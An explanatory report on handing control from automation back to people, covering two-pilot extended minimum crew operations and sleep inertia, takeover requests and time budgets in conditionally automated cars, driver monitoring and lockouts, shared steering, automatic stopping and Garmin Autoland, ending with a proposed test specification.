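On long flights, airlines usually carry three or four pilots so that two can stay in the cockpit while the others rest. Manufacturers and regulators have been studying whether two would be enough, an arrangement called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept.

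A sleeping backup pilot would take far longer to respond than a driver in a Level 3 car. Somebody or something has to wake the pilot, who then has to reach the controls, learn what has happened, and overcome *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and poor performance that follow waking.

A 2000 review by Patricia Tassi and Alain Muzet found that reported durations of sleep inertia ranged from one minute to four hours, but concluded that it rarely exceeds 30 minutes in people who aren't seriously short of sleep. It tends to be worse when someone wakes from deep sleep. European guidance on short cockpit naps allows for sleep inertia with a 20-minute recovery period, during which the pilot shouldn't take control.

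Air France 447 crashed less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, even with two pilots awake at the controls. Under eMCO, only one pilot would have been at the controls while the other rested. A resting pilot who needs 20 minutes to be ready can help with a slow fuel leak or a change of destination, but the pilot at the controls would have to manage a sudden upset, including any startle or surprise, alone.

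#### What the European study concluded

EASA contracted the Dutch aerospace centre NLR to study the safety of eMCO and of flights with only one pilot throughout, with a budget of €930,000 (EASA, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*). The planned eMCO experiments covered normal flight, failures, sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, evaluated how flying alone affected pilots' workload, situation awareness and decisions.

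EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. Its concerns included sleep inertia, drowsiness, physiological needs (presumably including going to the toilet), the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and how to detect that the lone pilot is incapacitated. This doesn't prove that eMCO is unsafe, but a regulator shouldn't need that proof before refusing a change that removes a safeguard.

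Detecting incapacity may be the hardest of these problems, because a pilot who has passed out can't call for help. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, argue that suitable sensors and algorithms either don't exist or aren't reliable enough. They also think data from today's long flights can't predict how boredom and in-flight sleep would affect eMCO crews. Simons took part in EASA's study, so the commentary isn't fully independent support for the study's conclusion.

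#### The case for fewer pilots

Supporters of reduced crews argue that cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight and that the autopilot already does nearly all the flying. Airlines would need fewer pilots on long routes, which would cut costs and ease shortages. A pilot who could sleep longer during cruise might also be more alert for the landing, when the workload is higher. Better automation could handle an emergency, such as a loss of cabin pressure, until the second pilot was ready.

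Some of this is plausible, but people also monitor automation badly during quiet hours, and a lone pilot has no colleague to notice lapses. Any benefit from rest would have to outweigh that risk. The argument about better automation depends on aircraft that don't yet exist, and EASA agrees that cockpits would have to change first. afm.aero (2025) reports that the agency has paused work towards authorising single-pilot operations, while Airbus is expected to continue its research. If sleep inertia can last 20 or 30 minutes, the new cockpit would need to keep the aircraft safe for at least that long with nobody fit to fly it.

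## Which measures reduce the delay, and how well do they work?

A sleeping pilot may need 20 minutes to become fit to fly, while a driver using a phone may need only a few seconds to start steering. Designers can alert people sooner, make the alert easier to act on, keep people readier to take over, or build a vehicle that can handle the situation when nobody responds. Most of these measures have a side effect, often that people come to rely on them.

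### Earlier and staged requests

Some cars could issue their takeover requests much earlier. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars met situations that their automated steering couldn't handle. One issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have taken over too late.

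How early a takeover request should come depends on what the designer wants the driver to do best. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice and most safely with 7, and another in which drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. A car's sensors often can't detect a hazard 16 seconds ahead, but a map may show that the car is approaching a place where hazards are likely. The car can then give the driver a mild alert to look up, and request a takeover only if it needs one.

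A 2019 simulator experiment compared two warning systems with 38 drivers who were playing games on a tablet as the car approached pedestrian crossings at 50 km/h. One system issued a request to monitor the road 12 seconds before each crossing and, if pedestrians appeared, a takeover request 5 seconds before it. The other issued only the takeover request.

| Average result | Request only | Alert, then request |
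|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel | 2.64 s after the request | 0.38 s before the request |
| Start of braking | 2.30 s after the request | 1.86 s after the request |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s |

At a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking 0.44 seconds sooner reduces speed by another 3.5 m/s, or 13 km/h. The alert also caused almost no unnecessary braking. Drivers braked once in 114 approaches where no pedestrian appeared.

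On the last drive, pedestrians appeared after the alert, but the car issued no takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers hit them despite having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had relied on getting a request. The others started braking about half a second later than at their previous request. The instructions had warned everyone that a request would come only if the car detected the hazard. The alert may well have helped even here, because without it more drivers would probably have been looking at the tablet, but it did not make drivers respond as promptly as a request had.

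The gap between the two signals also affects how quickly drivers take over. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tested 32 drivers aged 19 to 26 who were playing *Tetris* on a phone while the car drove at 100 km/h. A voice said "attention please", then "take over please" 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later. The second message always came 7 seconds before the hazard. Drivers took over faster with gaps of 5 or 7 seconds than with 3 or 9, and were best prepared with 5.

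A gap of three seconds between the two warnings is probably too short for drivers to put down a phone and look around, and nine seconds may be long enough for them to return to the game. In the pedestrian experiment, which used a gap of 7 seconds, drivers had gone back to the tablet by the time of the request in 7 of 68 cases. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave every driver both messages on an otherwise empty road, so their results help to choose a gap but can't show that two warnings are better than one.

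### Requests that identify the problem

A takeover request can tell the driver that something is wrong, what is wrong, or what the driver must do. In Kim's road study, most failed attempts to take control happened with the display that left out what the driver must do, which is direct evidence for including it.

The benefit of naming the hazard is less certain. Indicating its location did not speed up takeovers in the meta-analysis of 129 experiments. Informative requests are often louder or more urgent, so the effect of the information is hard to isolate. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that varies these features separately. It combines two levels of sound, two sets of senses and two levels of meaning into eight requests, which drivers receive 4 to 10 seconds before roadworks.

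Extra information also takes time to read. Carsten and Martens discuss a Tesla display that showed the surrounding vehicles the car had detected. They think it was better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, because a driver would have to work out what the car had missed, while looking at a screen instead of the road. They would prefer to see such a display at Levels 3 and 4. For urgent situations, they want interfaces that prompt a practised reaction with little thought.

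When a driver has only a few seconds to take over, the request should therefore state the required action first. A diagnosis is more useful in an aircraft at cruising altitude, where the crew usually have time to use it. This is why the BEA wanted a dedicated warning for the failure that confused the crew of flight 447.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

A 7-second time budget for taking over control may be enough on an empty road but too short in dense traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested this in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each of 57 drivers completed nine takeovers at 100 km/h, always with a 7-second budget, in traffic ranging from 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover request, drivers compared a box's position with its position zero, one or two steps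 earlier.

Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and shorter times to collision. It also left drivers less satisfied, more worried and more likely to want extra time. A harder memory task reduced the time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

Liang and colleagues then looked at the *takeover buffer*, the part of the time budget that remains after the driver has taken control. Drivers performed best with 5 to 6 seconds left. From the buffers that drivers said they wanted, the researchers derived a rule:

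- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer than 3 seconds, add 5.30 seconds.

A driver likely to take over in 2 seconds would get a time budget of 8.35 seconds, and one likely to take over in 5 seconds would get 10.3 seconds. On average, these budgets differed from what the drivers had asked for by 13 per cent less than a fixed 7-second budget did.

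This is weak evidence for adapting the budget. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer *fixed* budget might have suited them just as well, and they never experienced an adaptive one. Because every budget was 7 seconds, the drivers with 5- to 6-second buffers were those who took over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were more skilled or had less traffic around them. In an earlier experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers could compare buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and most preferred 4.

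The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds, but 3.1 seconds gives only 8.4. A designer would need to smooth out this drop.

More time isn't always available. At 100 km/h, a time budget of 10.3 seconds means the car must detect the hazard from 286 metres away. Liang and colleagues accept that after a sudden event, such as another car cutting in, the car should warn or act at once. They also caution that a request made long before any visible problem can look like a false alarm. The safest conclusion from their experiment is that manufacturers should test a time budget in dense traffic before relying on it. Mercedes-Benz already gives drivers 10 seconds, about as long as the rule would give a slow driver.

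### Can a car tell whether the driver is ready?

To adapt the time budget to a driver, the car must predict how long that driver will need to take over. Researchers have tried to predict this from gaze, heartbeat, sweat and brain activity.

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested several of these signals in a simulator. Drivers had to take over because of a pedestrian or a stationary crash scene. Before taking over, they had no extra task, held a conversation or did a memory task.

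The hazard affected the length of the takeover manoeuvre far more than the task did. With no task, the whole manoeuvre lasted about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less for the crash scene, and neither task significantly changed its length. Practice may explain some of this difference, because the pedestrian is labelled as the first event in the analysis and the crash scene as the second.

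Several bodily signals moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Drivers had about five bursts of skin conductance, a sign of arousal, when they had no task, but about two with the memory task. They also rated the memory task as less demanding than having no task. Blood oxygen at the front of the brain fell in some conditions where it should have risen. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to happen is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the tasks because they expected a takeover. A car that treated low arousal as a sign of readiness would have rated drivers doing the memory task as more ready than drivers who were only watching the road.

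Azimi and colleagues conclude that cars should combine several kinds of sensor. Their results seem to better support their other proposal, adapting the takeover request to the hazard, for example by warning earlier about a pedestrian than about a stationary obstacle.

Monitoring drivers' gaze is more promising. The warning signs that Tivesten and colleagues found on Volvo's test track can identify drivers who need help, but they are hard to convert into a number of seconds.

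### Reminders and lockouts

Driver monitoring can detect when drivers look away, and its reminders probably prevent some of the crashes this causes. They probably prevent few of the crashes caused by drivers waiting for the car to act. On Volvo's test track, some drivers crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Every driver in those experiments received reminders, so the crash rate without them is unknown.

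A lockout adds a penalty. Cabrall and colleagues used owners' videos to reconstruct how Tesla's Autopilot responded, around 2017, to a driver who ignored a message to hold the wheel:

| Time after the first message | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 2 s | The edge of the display began to pulse |
| 15 s | It beeped twice |
| 25 s | It beeped four times |
| 30 s | It withdrew automated steering for the rest of the drive, beeped continuously and began to slow |
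| 37 s | It switched on the hazard lights |

Tesla's warning sequence was the longest among the seven manufacturers examined. Volvo's system appeared to give one warning and never escalate, and Infiniti's appeared not to react to inattention at all. But at 120 km/h, a Tesla would travel a kilometre between the first message and the lockout.

The threat of losing the automation gives drivers a reason to put the phone down, but Cabrall and colleagues did not test whether it works. The threat can't deter someone who has fallen asleep. A lockout also leaves all the driving to a person who was just inattentive. That may restore a texting driver's concentration, but if the driver is drowsy, it could be more dangerous than leaving the automated steering on while the car finds a place to stop.

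### Sharing the steering

Most cars transfer steering all at once. With shared control, the car blends the driver's steering with its own and gradually gives the driver a larger share. If *k* is the driver's share, which rises from 0 to 1, then

steering applied = (1 − *k*) × car's steering + *k* × driver's steering

Suppose the driver's share of steering control, *k*, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 3 seconds. One second in, while the car is steering straight ahead, a startled driver jerks the wheel by 30°. The driver's share is one-third, so the car responds as if the wheel had turned 10°. This reduction helps if the driver overreacted, but is dangerous if the driver was trying to avoid debris. A sensible design would yield to firm steering, but it would then have to distinguish a deliberate swerve from a startled jerk.

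*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) describes an experiment in which 26 people took over steering with and without guiding forces on the wheel. They knew about the forces in advance and were told to take over as soon as they noticed the request. This design is suitable for testing how smoothly people steer, but it can't show whether the guiding forces help a distracted person respond sooner.

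*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) describes a harder test. The automation stopped working on a misty city road, leaving 32 drivers with manual or shared control, and the car ahead then braked suddenly. This is closer to the real danger of a second problem just after the takeover. Shared control acts only after a driver responds, so it can't make a distracted driver look up.

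### Training drivers and pilots

Practice appears to be one of the more effective ways to reduce the delay for drivers. In the meta-analysis, drivers took over faster the second time, and in the pedestrian experiment, they braked about a quarter of a second sooner at the second request than at the first.

Explanations alone help less. In a US experiment on Level 3 driving, people watched one of two videos, ending with either a reminder of their responsibilities or a description of automation's future benefits. The reminder made little difference to how they monitored the road or took over, whereas hands-on practice improved some aspects of their takeovers. A training session also did not prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track.

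People who practise taking over only after a clear request learn to respond to the request, as the drivers who hit the pedestrians had. Training should therefore also include hazards that come without a request. It is unclear how long the benefit of practice lasts, since a driver may go months without a real takeover.

Airlines teach pilots how the automation works, how their own attention drifts and how to divide work with a machine. They have also made pilots who trusted the automation too much practise with it switched off. Pilots return to the simulator regularly, which drivers are not required to do. In the United States, the airline crash rate hardly changed between 1983 and 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. It fell later, around the time that airlines built research on how pilots work with automation into their training. The training may have contributed,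 but other things were changing too, so the timing doesn't prove it.

### Cars that stop by themselves

A minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping the car, does not depend on the driver responding to a handover request. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that let its driver sleep in a reclining seat. To hand over control, the car raised the seat, announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds and sounded a tone every 5 seconds. The tone became continuous for the last 5 seconds, and then the car stopped.

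A fallback that starts only when the driver doesn't respond protects a driver who stays asleep. It gives less protection to one who wakes after 20 seconds and grabs the wheel but is too groggy to drive, because the car counts the grab as a response. A car that allows sleep therefore needs some way to check how well the driver is steering and to take control back.

Stopping is also dangerous if the car is still in a traffic lane. Imagine that it has stopped on a motorway where the traffic is moving at 120 km/h. A van approaches and changes lanes 2 seconds before it would have hit the car. The driver behind, who was following the van at a distance of 2 seconds, now sees the stopped car 4 seconds ahead. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², this driver must begin full braking within

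4 − 2.8 = 1.2 s

or steer into another lane, if there is room. As in San Antonio, driver assistance may not react to the stopped car.

Stopping in a live lane is usually better than driving on with nobody in control. The car can reduce the danger by switching on its hazard lights, slowing gently and, if it can still steer, continuing to a hard shoulder or an exit. Gentle early braking gives the driver more time to take over, but it may surprise drivers behind. To judge whether these manoeuvres work, regulators would need to know how often cars perform them, where the cars stop and how many get hit.

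### An aircraft that lands itself

For an aircraft, the equivalent of pulling over is an automatic landing. Garmin introduced Autoland for small aircraft in 2019. The system chooses an airport, flies there, communicates with air traffic control and lands.

Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin rapidly lost pressure at 23,000 feet and the pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

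Garmin confirmed that Autoland was activated and landed the aircraft (AIN, 2025). *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system "was activated". The aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only that February, according to King Air Magazine, so the system can be added to old aircraft.

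However, AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that, according to the operator, neither pilot was incapacitated and the crew deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". Despite the headline, the system could still have started automatically, since the crew's decision was to leave it on.

The flight shows that Autoland can complete a real landing after a real failure, but it was not a rescue of an unconscious pilot, and one success is little evidence of how often the system would fail. As a side effect, the automated radio messages wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. Clearing the way for the aircraft was right either way, but controllers need to know whether anyone on board might still take over.

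### When most warnings are false

Each of these systems needs a threshold for issuing a warning. If the threshold is very high, some warnings will come too late or not at all. If it is very low, most warnings will be false, even when the system's detection is very good.

Suppose a driver uses a system for an hour a day, and a hazard that needs the driver occurs once in every 10,000 minutes. That is about two a year. The manufacturer can choose among three settings:

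| Setting | Real hazards detected | False alarms in hazard-free driving | Warnings per year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1 per 100 minutes | 221 | 1% |
| Middle | 95% | 1 per 1,000 minutes | 24 | 9% |
| Strict | 80% | 1 per 10,000 minutes | 4 | 44% |

For the middle setting, a million minutes of driving contain 100 hazards, of which the system detects 95. The other 999,900 minutes produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the share of real warnings is

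95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

If drivers get used to false alarms, they might respond in time to, say, 60 per cent of real warnings at the sensitive setting, 80 per cent at the middle one and 95 per cent at the strict one. Out of 100 hazards, they would then respond in time to about 59, 76 and 76. The sensitive setting would protect the fewest drivers even though it detects the most hazards. All these rates are invented, but experiments on automated driving have found that people rely less on warnings after false alarms.

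Warnings that are always right also cause a problem, because drivers start to treat silence as proof of safety. Staged requests are a reasonable compromise. The car can alert the driver to look up when it is unsure, since a false alert only makes the driver glance up, and keep the takeover request for hazards it has detected. In the pedestrian experiment, 60 per cent of the alerts came before a crossing with no pedestrians, and drivers still responded to them. But those sessions lasted about 14 minutes, and drivers might be less patient with false alerts after a year.

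### A specification for takeover requests

An assessor can check much of this before a car goes on sale. *PADA-AD Test* offers a standardised way to measure how well drivers take over, which would make results easier to compare across cars. The times below are starting points for testing, in addition to the legal minimums.

| Requirement to check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A sound or vibration accompanies every visual request. | Takeovers were about 1.4 s slower with visual requests alone, though few experiments compared them directly. |
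| The request states the action that transfers control, and new users get it right first time. | In Kim's study, 16 of the 19 failures occurred with the display that left this out. |
| If the car can anticipate a hazard, it alerts the driver about 5 s before the takeover request. | Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found this the best of four gaps, with young drivers on an empty road. |
| In dense traffic, slow drivers still have about 5 s left after taking control. | Liang and colleagues linked this buffer to better takeovers, but did not vary the budget. |
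| A hand on the wheel does not by itself end automated control. | Kuehn and colleagues' drivers took several more seconds to check their mirrors and speed. |
| Tests report each person's first takeover separately and count everyone who never responds. | Second takeovers were a second faster, and averages usually omit people who don't respond. |
| At least one test hazard comes without a request. | Three of 38 drivers hit pedestrians while waiting for one. |
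| The manufacturer reports what share of requests were necessary. | With rare hazards, a system that detects 95% of them can still be wrong in 9 of 10 warnings. |
| If nobody answers, the car leaves the traffic lane whenever it safely can. | Two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in live lanes, for reasons not yet public. |
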